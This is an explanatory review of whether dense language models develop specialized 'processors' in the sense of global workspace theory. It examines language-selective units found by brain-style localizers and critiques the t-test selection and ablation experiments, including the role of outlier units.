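# Emergent functional specialization inside dense language models

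## Dense language models and the processors of global workspace theory

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Most such models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks dozens of similar blocks. In a *dense* transformer, every weight (every number that training adjusts) takes part in processing every token, and the designers do not set aside one part for grammar and another for French. Yet researchers who examine trained dense models find units that respond mainly to language, neurons that fire mainly for one human language, and groups of neurons that behave like hidden experts. This division of labour is usually called functional specialization, and it is emergent when training produces it without anyone planning it.

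Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the mind as a large collection of specialized processors that work unconsciously and in parallel, and exchange information through a small shared store. The theory describes what a processor does in enough detail to compare it with the findings about language models, though the comparison requires a little knowledge of how a transformer computes.

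### Inside a transformer block

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often in the thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so an early block's output stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. This running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

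The first of a block's two parts, attention, carries information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token is and averages the information at those positions, weighted by relevance. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and the block adds their combined output to the residual stream.

The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position on its own. In its simplest form it computes

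FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

Here x is the vector from the residual stream, after some rescaling. W₁ is a matrix with *m* rows and *d* columns, where *m* is commonly about four times *d*, so multiplying x by W₁ gives a longer list of *m* numbers. The function σ acts on each number separately; one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest. W₂, with *d* rows and *m* columns, turns the list back into a vector of the original length, which the block adds to the residual stream.

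The same formula is easier to picture as a sum over the *m* hidden numbers:

FFN(x) = σ(w₁·x) v₁ + σ(w₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(wₘ·x) vₘ

where wᵢ is the i-th row of W₁ and vᵢ the i-th column of W₂. Each term is a small conditional rule. If x points in the direction wᵢ, add some of vᵢ. All the rules in a layer apply at once and none depends on another's result, but they all add to the same vector, and the next block reads only the total. (Many recent models use a gated version, in which another matrix product scales each hidden number. The sum keeps its form.)

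### Units, neurons and features

Studies of specialization measure different things inside the model, and their results are easy to confuse. Here, a *unit* is one coordinate of the residual stream, measured after one block. A *neuron* is one hidden activation inside a feed-forward layer, one σ(wᵢ·x) in the sum above. A model with 32 blocks, residual vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16,384 neurons per feed-forward layer has 131,072 units and 524,288 neurons. One percent of its units and one percent of its neurons are therefore different sets of values, measured at different places in the model.

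Neurons are also somewhat more plausible as natural parts than the individual dimensions of the residual stream. In principle, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs from entirely different dimensions (details of the rescaling aside). This doesn't work for neurons, because the nonlinearity σ acts on each one separately.

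A *feature* is a direction in activation space that represents something, usually across many units (neurons). For example, a model might record "the text is French" with strength p by adding p to two units, A and B, and "the text is a question" with strength q by adding q to A and subtracting it from B. Unit A then holds p + q and unit B holds p − q. A later layer can recover both facts exactly, since the sum of the units is 2p and their difference is 2q. Because each unit carries both facts, setting A to zero makes the later layer misread both. This example has as many features as units, but with superposition, a model stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap.

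A study can find specialization among features but none among units. It can also find units that look specialized because a feature happens to load heavily on them.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have separate parts by design. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer with several smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router. The router is a small set of learned weights that scores every expert for each token. The model runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted according to their scores. If it runs two of eight experts, it doesn't use the weights of the other six for that token.

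The designers of a mixture-of-experts model set the boundaries between experts, and training determines what each expert does. An expert's role may not match a subject a person would recognise, such as chemistry or Spanish. But the boundaries are still clear, and one can switch off an expert without altering the others.

A dense model has no router and no boundaries between experts. It multiplies every token's vector by all of W₁ and all of W₂. But σ can turn a neuron's negative input into zero, in which case the neuron adds nothing to the sum. Some neurons could therefore be active together on some inputs and inactive together on others, so it is not unreasonable to search for experts in a dense model.

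### Global workspace theory

In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, Baars (1988) based global workspace theory on contrasts between conscious mental events and similar unconscious ones. Conscious processes are slow, error-prone and more or less serial, but they can handle nearly any content and relate any item to any other. Unconscious processes are fast and reliable within a narrow range, and many can run at once. For example, deliberately parsing a sentence by assigning each word its part of speech is very laborious, yet people parse sentences hundreds of times a day without noticing.

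Baars explained the contrast with the image of a hall full of experts, each with a private jargon, facing one large blackboard. No chairman assigns the work. Experts compete or cooperate to get a message onto the board, where everyone can see it and whoever can use it responds. The experts represent the processors, and the board represents the global workspace. As a first approximation, which later chapters of the book refine, what is on the board is conscious and everything else is not.

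The idea of a blackboard, a memory shared by separate processors, came from artificial intelligence. Hearsay, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, had separate "knowledge sources" that posted guesses to a shared memory, where other sources could support or weaken them. It could handle almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a room with ordinary noise. Its builders later found a better method for the acoustic part and dropped the shared memory from the successor program, Harpy. Baars compared this to human learning, in which a new task needs many processors cooperating through the workspace until practice allows a single specialist to take over.

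*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposes that the brain has two computational spaces. One is a single workspace of heavily interconnected neurons with long-range axons, fibres that carry signals to distant regions. The other is a set of modular processors for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention. The workspace becomes active in effortful tasks that the processors cannot handle alone, and it then mobilizes some processor neurons and suppresses others.

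Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache restated this version in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on a language model. In their account, a stimulus too weak to reach awareness sets off a limited wave of activity in specialized circuits that soon dies away. A stimulus that does reach awareness triggers what they call ignition, in which activity jumps abruptly, after about 250 milliseconds, into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many connected regions. The workspace selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all the receiving processors, including those that produce speech, which is why people can report what they are conscious of.

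*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) contrasts the global workspace with another way a mind could be organized, a pairwise architecture in which modules send information directly to one another rather than pooling it. So a system can have specialized modules and still lack the architecture that global workspace theory describes.

### What a processor does

Baars defined a processor as a "relatively unitary, organized set of processes" that work together to serve a particular function. This definition and the surrounding texts suggest five features of a processor: a special function, parallel operation, autonomy, exchange with the workspace, and work that is not consciously accessible.

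In global workspace theory, each processor has a special function. A syntax processor is of little use for vision, and a motor processor cannot do arithmetic. Baars allowed processors to adapt a little and to contain other processors, so a language processor may contain one for syntax, which may contain one for noun phrases. Several processors can also join for a task and then behave as one. Riding a bicycle, for example, combines balance, vision and limb control into a single skill, and when the rider gets off, those processors are free to be used for walking.

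Baars claims that processors can work in parallel, but they need not always do so. When one step needs the result of another, as in some of the stages from sound to meaning, even unconscious processors have to run in sequence.

An autonomous processor works largely by itself, with much communication inside it and little across its border. Baars's best illustration is a type of experiment on word recognition. Subjects heard "They all rose", where the last word can only be a verb, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters such as "stood" or "flower" was an English word. For the first few hundred milliseconds, "stood", which is related to the verb, had no advantage over "flower", which is related to the noun. The process that looks up word meanings apparently retrieved both senses without using the sentence's grammar, and context had an effect only afterwards. Baars nonetheless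 called processors only "relatively isolated and autonomous", and he expected the processors for syntax and meaning to help each other with ambiguous sentences.

Processors compete to place content in the workspace, and they receive the content it broadcasts, at least when they can use it. Butlin and colleagues list conditions under which the workspace's content must be available to all modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote this list but reject that requirement, arguing that adding one module that only sends content and never receives it would hardly make a conscious system unconscious.

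The last mark of a processor is that its work is not consciously accessible. Baars's standard example is syntax, since professional linguists have no more insight into their own parsing than anyone else. Another example is an experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, in which people held a few digits in memory and judged whether a new digit was among them. With practice they stopped noticing any comparison. Their reaction times grew with the number of digits in memory but did not depend on the match's position in the list, so the search seems to have continued to the end of the list even after finding a match, which no one searching deliberately would do.

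This list does not include location. The 2023 paper *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes each processor as confined to a restricted neural network, but Baars wrote that most brain functions lack sharp boundaries and may spread widely through the cortex. The discussion of how strictly to read this restriction and the five marks comes after the experiments.

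### What "unconscious" means here

Philosophers distinguish two senses of the word "conscious". In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's wording, a state is access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Below, "unconscious" is used only in the access sense, to mean not available for report and reasoning. Baars used a similar test, counting people as conscious of an event if they could say so immediately afterwards and an experimenter could check that the report was accurate. He called a process unconscious if strong evidence showed it was there and people could not report it even under the best conditions. Calling a computation in a language model unconscious in the access sense leaves open whether anything in the model is phenomenally conscious.

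Researchers dispute whether global workspace theory is true of human consciousness. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, cites a survey in which just over half of consciousness researchers accepted the theory or found it promising, and about as many said the same of some of its rivals. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, objects that the theory has no agreed set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Two peripheral neurons joined to a tiny recurrent workspace might meet its functional criteria, but its defenders are reluctant to call such a network conscious. This objection is a problem for anyone using the theory to judge whether a machine is conscious, but less of a problem for a comparison that uses only the theory's description of processors. That description could fit a language model well or badly even if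 the theory were wrong about experience.

In 2023, Chalmers wrote that standard language models did not seem to have a global workspace. But Dehaene and Naccache argue in their 2026 commentary that Anthropic's model Claude develops a division between modules and workspace during training, although its architecture starts without one. They identify the workspace with the J-space, a set of representations that the model is poised to put into words. They stress that the J-space consists of directions in units that also carry other content, whereas the brain would be expected to have dedicated cells. If the workspace has no units of its own, the processors may have none either. Are the specializations that researchers have found in dense models processors in the theory's sense, or are they features spread over shared units?

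## How a brain-imaging localizer finds language-selective units

In global workspace theory, a processor has a special function. The simplest evidence that part of a system has such a function is selectivity. A unit or brain region is *selective* for language if it responds more to language than to some comparison material. A selective region may also respond to other things, and its response does not show that it is necessary for the task.

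Research on the human brain has examples of both gaps. The brain's language areas respond to some degree when people judge the meaning of pictures, so they don't respond exclusively to language. But Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) point out in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, have no trouble with the picture task. Another study makes the distinction in its title, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*.

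### The localizer for the human brain

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, each a few millimetres across. Early studies of language usually averaged brain activity across participants, voxel by voxel. But language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so averaging blurs them together with neighbouring areas. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) looked for the language areas in each participant separately. They used a localizer, a contrast between two sets of stimuli that picks out the voxels that respond more to one set than the other.

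Participants read sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". The two conditions have similar letters and sounds, so subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences should remove most of the brain activity related to letters and sounds and leave the activity related to word meaning and grammar. The difference may also reflect attention, since people may find sentences more interesting. To address this, a second experiment added a memory test, which is harder for non-words and so should draw more attention to them. The activation maps looked much the same. In a third experiment, participants both read and heard the stimuli.

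No voxel passed the statistical threshold in more than 18 of the first 25 participants. The team therefore divided the brain into 180 zones based on where participants' activations tended to overlap, and kept the 16 zones in which at least 80% of participants had some active tissue. Within each zone, they used each person's own active voxels. Each region then had to meet four criteria. In scans not used to choose the voxels, sentences had to produce a stronger response than both non-words and a blank fixation screen. The stronger response to sentences than to non-words also had to recur in new participants, and again when those participants listened to the sentences and non-words. Thirteen regions met these criteria, although three had a marginal result on one of them.

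Researchers now use a simpler procedure, taking five broad zones in the left hemisphere and keeping the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values in each. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes this procedure, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* presents a recent version that needs very little time in the scanner.

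### The human language network and its critics

The 2024 review by Fedorenko and colleagues describes these areas as one network in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Its combined tissue would be about the size of a strawberry, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, both when people understand language and when they produce it. It responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any of the non-linguistic inputs and tasks the review compared, including music and numerical problems. People with brain damage mostly limited to this network can lose their language and still do mathematics.

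In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues found sensitivity to both grammar and vocabulary across the whole network, so it does not seem to have a separate part for each. This finding doesn't support Baars's picture of a syntax processor nested inside a language processor, though a processor need not have its own location.

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, dispute that the brain has a language-selective network. They call the localizer "tautological" because researchers use a language contrast to define the regions and then test the same regions for selectivity to language. They also argue that averaging over many voxels and many kinds of linguistic material exaggerates the selectivity, and that individual linguistic processes involve regions all over the brain.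 On their account, the supposed network is a set of hubs that coordinate those regions, and they doubt it could understand text if it were kept alive but isolated from the rest of the brain.

The charge that the localizer is circular is partly right. If researchers choose voxels because they respond more to sentences than to non-words, the same difference will appear when they look at the same data again, so Fedorenko's group measures the responses in separate data. But choosing voxels this way does not guarantee a weak response to arithmetic or music, so the weak response is a real finding. Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko also detected the network without the localizer, in people who were resting or doing something unrelated to language, such as a puzzle, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*.

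On the wider question, the two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Fedorenko (2025), answering the critics in a series of posts, agreed that many parts of the brain respond to language but maintained that only linguistic input drives the voxels of the language network. This claim is stronger than the review's, which allows for some response to pictures. *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* is also evidence against it, so it is safer to call the network "selective" for language than to say that only language drives it.

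### Selecting units in a language model

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same contrast to 18 language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Each model processed 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, all taken from the stimuli that neuroscientists use. Models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, so the non-word strings would have had more tokens than the sentences. To match the lengths, the team cut every text to at most 12 tokens. As a result, each model probably received most of each sentence but only the first few non-words of each string.

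The team recorded the value of every unit (each coordinate of the residual stream after each block) at the last token of each text, which gave 240 values per unit for sentences and 240 for non-words. They compared the two sets with a t-test, ranked all the units by the result, and called the top 1% the model's language network. In a model with 32 blocks and 131,072 units, the network has 1,310 units, which may come from any block.

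The localizer compares the *magnitudes* of a unit's activations for sentences and non-words. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which follows the same procedure with other sentences, states that absolute values are taken first. This makes sense for a coordinate that can be positive or negative, but it means the localizer can miss a unit whose activations differ mainly in sign. For example, a unit that averages +3 for sentences and −3 for non-words, with the same spread, distinguishes the two very well, but the localizer does not select it because its magnitudes are equal and its t-value is therefore about zero.

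### What the t-value measures

The test is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two conditions have the same spread:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean magnitude for sentences and m₂ is its mean for non-words. The standard deviations s₁ and s₂ measure how much the values vary within each condition, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts, both 240.

Suppose unit A has a mean of 0.9 for sentences and 0.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both conditions. Unit B has means of 40 and 38 and a standard deviation of 4. Then

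t for unit A = (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.64/240 + 0.64/240) = 0.4 / 0.073 = 5.48

t for unit B = (40 − 38) / √(16/240 + 16/240) = 2 / 0.365 = 5.48

The two units tie, although they behave very differently. Sentences nearly double the activity of unit A and raise that of unit B by 5%. Unit B is always strongly active and varies slightly with the kind of text. The ranking can't tell them apart because the t-value divides the difference by the spread, and multiplying all of a unit's activations by 50 multiplies both. (The difference matters later for ablation, since setting unit B to zero removes a value of about 40 from every text.)

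Other measures would distinguish units A and B. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures a voxel's selectivity as the difference between its responses to sentences and non-words. By that measure, unit B is five times as selective as unit A. But unit A is more selective by the ratio of the two responses, which is closer to how the 2024 review describes the human network.

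A high t-value doesn't mean that a unit separates the two kinds of text well, either. A t-value as high as unit B's 5.48 would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Yet if the unit's values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen sentence gives a higher value than a randomly chosen non-word string only about 64% of the time. With 240 texts of each kind, even a small average difference can produce a high t-value.

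Two groups of units can have similar t-values but very different effect sizes. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested a model trained to arrange its units on a simulated sheet of tissue. It reports t = 28.1 for the group of units that the language localizer picked out, and t = 25.4 for the group that a localizer for reasoning about minds picked out. However, d′, which expresses the difference in standard deviations, is 1.39 for the language group and only 0.15 for the other. These tests compare responses across units rather than across texts, but t-values and effect sizes can differ in the same way when comparing texts.

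### Where the units lie and what they respond to

In the models AlKhamissi and colleagues studied, the language-selective units cluster in particular layers. The pattern stays much the same after further training to follow instructions. The team also calculated an index for each layer, roughly the share of its units whose responses to the two conditions differ significantly after correction for multiple tests.

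The team gave ten of the models new sentences, new non-word strings, scrambled sentences that kept the words but lost the grammar, and Jabberwocky sentences. Jabberwocky replaces a sentence's content words with made-up ones ("after the bonter melivered the perlen"), which keeps the grammar but removes most of the meaning. The human language network responds most strongly to sentences, least to non-words, and at levels in between to the other two. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, and randomly chosen units did not. The language units also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences with the same number of tokens.

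The units' responses to code and arithmetic are more informative than their responses to new sentences and non-words. The procedure selected units that respond more to sentences than to non-words, so finding the same difference in new examples shows only that the selection was not a fluke of the first set. The weaker response to code makes it less likely that the units simply respond to familiar text, because training data contains plenty of code. Familiarity could otherwise explain the original difference, since ordinary sentences are constant in training data and strings like "cron dactor did mamp" almost never appear. The units could still respond more to ordinary English prose than to everything else.

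The complaint about averaging applies to models too. For the human network, Fedorenko could answer the critics by showing a single voxel's responses to 500 sentences. The published profiles for models are averages over more than a thousand selected units and over ten models. They could result from nearly every unit responding the same way, or from some units responding to words and others to grammar.

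### Predicting brain recordings

The team also tested whether the selected units resemble the human language network in finer detail. They gave the models sentences that people had read in a scanner, and fitted a regression to predict the brain's response to each sentence from a weighted sum of the units' activations. They scored the regression by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to sentences not used to fit it.

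There were two sets of recordings. In one, 15 people read short passages on 24 topics. In the other, five people read 1,000 separate six-word sentences, and noise in the data limits even a perfect prediction to a correlation of about 0.56. For each set, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the most language-selective units with equally large random samples. Their permutation test estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance:

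| Share of all units | Units in a model with 131,072 | p-value, passages | p-value, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 40 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 81 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 163 | 0.138 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25% | 327 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

With 40 or 81 units, the language-selective ones predict the brain better than random ones in both sets of recordings. For the passages the advantage is no longer significant at 0.125%, and for the single sentences it is gone at 0.5%. At 1%, the size that defines the "language network" in the first place, there is no significant advantage in either. (Ten models are a small sample, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.)

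The likely reason is that a regression can combine units. If the information that predicts brain activity is in features spread over many coordinates, any large enough sample of units will contain most of it, and the regression will find the right weights. The language-selective units carry more of this information per unit, but other units carry it too, whereas one might expect a separate language-processing part to be the only place that carried it.

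It's also unclear how much a good prediction of brain activity reveals about how a model processes language. According to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, most of the resemblance between models and the language network comes from the meanings of words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes research that followed models over 300 billion tokens of training and found that their match with the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined.

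### How much depends on the selection rule

A rule that keeps the top 1% of units always returns a language network, even in a model where no unit distinguishes sentences from non-words. In such a model with 131,072 units, random variation would still lift about 1,310 of them above t = 2.33, and the rule would select them. The 2010 human study used a significance threshold, which can select no units. The models AlKhamissi and colleagues tested clearly do contain language-selective units, given the index for each layer and the responses to new sentences. But the 1% rule doesn't measure how many there are. The team notes that the random units in its ablation experiments, drawn from outside the selected set, may include some that are also significantly selective. Because the ranking is continuous, a different percentage would change the network's boundary.

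AlKhamissi and colleagues used a single contrast for language, so it remains open whether another contrast would pick out the same units. Researchers have tested different contrasts extensively in people. Speech against reversed speech picks out much the same brain areas as sentences against non-words, and *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found that each person's language areas stay in the same place across six versions of the task.

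A related search gives some reason for doubt, because its results changed with the method. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons selective for Chinese or for English. When neurons were ranked by activation multiplied by estimated influence on the output, switching off the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English-selective neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five. When neurons were ranked by the size of their activation in nine models, the English effect became significant in seven and the Chinese effect disappeared in two.

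The procedure can also count the same residual-stream coordinate many times. Each block only adds to the stream, so coordinate 700 after block 20 is usually similar to coordinate 700 after block 19, but the procedure treats them as two units. A coordinate that becomes selective early and remains so can enter the language network once for every later block. The 1,310 units in the example could therefore represent anywhere from 41 to 1,310 different coordinates. This repetition may also explain some of the clustering in particular layers, since neighbouring layers hold nearly the same values.

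Voxels don't have an equivalent problem, because each is a separate piece of tissue. A voxel also has a fixed location in the brain, whereas rotating the residual stream without changing the model's outputs would make the localizer select different units.

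## What ablating language-selective units shows

A unit can be selective for language without the model needing it, so researchers ablate language-selective units (switch off or replace their activity) and test the model again.

If ablating a group of units makes the model fail a task it could do before, those units are *causally necessary* for that task. A group is *sufficient* if it can perform the task while uninformative activity replaces everything else in the model. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a group can be necessary without being sufficient, because ablating only some of the units a task depends on can harm performance. Necessity also doesn't show that a group carries out the task. Cutting both optic nerves would leave a person unable to read print, even though the nerves don't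 do the reading. A unit can also normally take part in a task without being necessary for it, if later layers compensate for its loss.

### The ablation experiment

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units in ten models, from GPT-2 Large to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In each model, they set the most language-selective 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of units to zero. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of units from the rest of the model, chosen in three random draws.

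They used three benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 sets of grammar tests. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. GLUE has eight broader tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The models didn't have to write anything. The team calculated the probability each model gave to every candidate answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, the scores were:

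| Share of units set to zero | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The smallest ablation removes between 46 and 256 units, depending on the model. Removing this many language-selective units lowers scores by 12 points, while removing random units barely changes them. The effect is 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for language-selective units and 0.1 for random ones. On BLiMP alone, zeroing 1% of language-selective units lowered average accuracy from 83% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

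The damage also shows in the models' text. Intact models continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With 1% of language-selective units set to zero, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and Llama 3.1 8B produced "of An O of An O of". After the random ablation, four of the five models compared still completed the saying correctly, and Gemma 2B's only error was replacing the dog with a lamb.

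Within GLUE, the ablation hurt performance most on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive. It had much less effect on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and WNLI, which asks what a pronoun refers to. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that these two tasks may rely on other units. Alternatively, the models' scores may have been too low to fall much, since four of the ten models scored below 50% on GLUE before any ablation, even though most of its tasks have only two possible answers.

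The effect also varies a lot between models. At 0.125%, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each lost 163 units, but Llama 2's average score fell from 72.4 to 51.6, while Llama 3.1's fell only from 77.1 to 75.4. Gemma 2B lost just 46 units, and its score fell from 69.7 to 45.4. Either Gemma concentrates its language processing in very few units, or those 46 include some that nearly every computation in the model relies on.

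### Outlier units

Hanna and colleagues argue that outlier units vital to the model could explain the whole result. In trained transformers, a few units have values up to 20 times as large as the others in the same layer, and just storing those values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. If the localizer picked out some of these units, zeroing them would badly damage the model whether or not they had anything to do with language. Zero may also lie far outside a unit's normal range, in which case later layers receive input unlike any they received in training.

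Units A and B, which tied in the t-test example, show how this could happen. On a typical sentence, zeroing unit A lowers its activation by 0.9, about one standard deviation, while zeroing unit B lowers its activation by 40, or ten standard deviations. Unit A is often close to zero on ordinary text, but unit B almost never is.

The harm from zeroing unit B would also spread beyond whatever B represents. Before attention or the feed-forward layer reads the residual vector, the model rescales it, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates, with unit B at 40 and the others at about 0.5. Its length with and without B is

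with B: √(40² + 4,095 × 0.5²) = 51.2

without B: √(4,095 × 0.5²) = 32.0

After rescaling, each of the other coordinates is 51.2 / 32.0 = 1.6 times as large as it would have been. Zeroing unit A changes the length by less than 0.1%.

Hanna and colleagues say that methods based on activation differences tend to find outliers because outliers have such large values. This part of their objection would hold for a ranking by raw differences, but size alone gives a unit no advantage in a t-test, as the tie between A and B shows. A t-test would select an outlier only if its value differed consistently between sentences and non-words. This is plausible, since the value might depend slightly on how common the last token is.

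A control in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* is evidence that the localizer's t-test doesn't favour units just because their activations are unusually large or variable. The study uses the same procedure to find units that respond more to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. For the control, the researchers took only grammatical sentences, arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, and ran the localizer on two separate portions of the material. If the test favoured such units, it would have picked the same ones both times, but the two selections overlapped by only 1.03%, about as much as two random 1% samples would. The test can still select an outlier whose activations differ between the real conditions.

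Outliers have distorted measurements of single units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, co-authored by Fedorenko, found that the first token of a sentence often had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as did some final tokens. The analysis excluded these tokens because they inflated the results. An ablation that zeroes a unit at every position also changes its activations on these tokens.

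### Other kinds of ablation and better controls

Mean ablation replaces a unit's value with its average over many texts. If half the texts are sentences and half are non-words, and all activations are positive, the average is 0.7 for unit A and 39 for unit B. For a typical sentence, ablation then changes A by 0.2 and B by 1, a quarter of a standard deviation in both cases. The model loses the information that the units carried about the text, but the units stay at their usual level. However, perhaps no real text would put all the ablated units at their averages at once.

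Activation patching replaces the chosen units' values with the values they take on a different input. To test subject-verb agreement, for example, one can run the model on "The keys on the cabinet", replace the units' values with those from "The key on the cabinet", and check whether the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are". The units take all of these values on real text, and the inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any change in the output comes from that difference. A similar test for the language localizer would copy values recorded on non-words into the model while it processes a sentence, which would lower unit A from 0.9 to 0.5 and unit B from 40 to 38.

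Better control groups would also help. Random draws consist mostly of ordinary units with small values, so zeroing them removes far less activity than zeroing a few outliers. A fairer comparison would match each selected unit with a random unit from the same layer that has a similar average magnitude. It would also repeat coordinates across successive blocks, as the localizer's selection can. If a coordinate is zeroed after only one block, the next block can write to it again, but zeroing it after every block removes it for good. Random draws rarely zero any coordinate that often. The most direct test would zero only the language-selective units that are not outliers.

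The original data contain a hint that a random sample can include vital units. In Gemma 2B, zeroing a random 0.5% of units lowered scores by less than one point on average, but zeroing 1% lowered them by more than nine. The model has 18 blocks, so a random 1% sample has a 17% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁸) of including any given coordinate after at least one block. Over three draws the chance is 42%, so one of the draws may well have included an outlier. For a single draw of 0.125% the chance is only 2%, which may partly explain why the smallest random ablations look so harmless.

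### Related experiments

No one seems to have repeated the original ablation with controls matched for magnitude, with the outliers left intact, or with each unit set to its own mean. The team that developed the localizer does not seem to have answered the objection directly, but several experiments on related localizers are relevant to it.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* zeroed the 1% of units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop from zeroing the selected units ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. When the researchers zeroed 5% of units, accuracy fell by 15.17 points for selected units and 12.72 for random ones, so most of the damage at that size depended little on which units they chose.

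The same study reports a mean ablation, in which ablating the selected units lowers performance by 7.88 points and ablating random ones lowers it by 5.82. The researchers set every ablated unit to one shared number, the mean over all units in all layers, so this isn't the test that Hanna and colleagues' objection calls for. In most of the models that mean is almost zero, so Unit B would still lose nearly all of its 40. In GPT-2 it is often well away from zero, so the procedure pushes ordinary units to values they may rarely take, which could explain some of the extra damage from ablating random units.

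*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) further supports the objection. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages, and used a similar localizer to find units for English grammar. When they zeroed units at the output of each block, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, the selected units mattered no more than random ones. When they instead zeroed feed-forward neurons and attention units inside the blocks, removing the selected ones reduced accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random ones. In these models, ablating the residual stream did general damage, while ablating smaller components identified units more specific to grammar.

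Those results changed when the researchers put a translation before each English sentence. Zeroing the selected block outputs now reduced performance by nearly 5%. The researchers attribute this to the relevant units having moved to the last layers, which left no later layers to compensate. If they are right, the text before a sentence can affect which units the model needs to judge it.

There is also evidence that localizers do not always select outlier units vital to the model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports ablating the units selected by a social-reasoning localizer in 20 models, with no credible decline on linguistic benchmarks. The damage in the original experiment is therefore not an automatic result of ablating whatever a localizer selects. But two members of the original team have since become more doubtful about the method. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for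 Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), they report that zeroing the *least* active units sometimes did more harm than zeroing the selected ones, and they question whether contrast localizers find causally relevant units. They did not retest the language localizer.

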